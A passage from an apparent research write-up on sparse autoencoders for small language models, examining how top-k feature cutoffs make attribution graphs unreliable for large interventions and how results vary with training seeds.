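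Such replacements are common. In five public pairs of autoencoders for small language models, switching off one internal feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one of these pairs, the graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Choosing the top $k$ features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121. Reducing a feature by 10% changed which features were active in 19% to 25% of cases, so the graphs are more reliable for small changes.

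*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* also keeps the top $k$ features, so this objection applies to its results. Its 97.7% accuracy is for single pairs of active features. If errors were independent, a change to one input feature would still have about an even chance of affecting at least one of 32 active output features in an unpredicted way. The objection probably matters less for the graphs of Draye and colleagues, where internal features are active whenever their score is positive. In a pair of autoencoders with that rule, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

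Li's corrected graph predicted the internal features better than the ordinary one, but it was worse at predicting the change in the language model's output on a task about choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the model's internal vector than occurred. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from the autoencoder's cutoff, not from the language model.

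The graphs also depend on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. When Li transferred a graph between two autoencoders trained from different starting points, much of it was lost, mainly because the matching features fell just below the second autoencoder's cutoff. Two autoencoders can therefore give different short lists of internal features for the same model and text.
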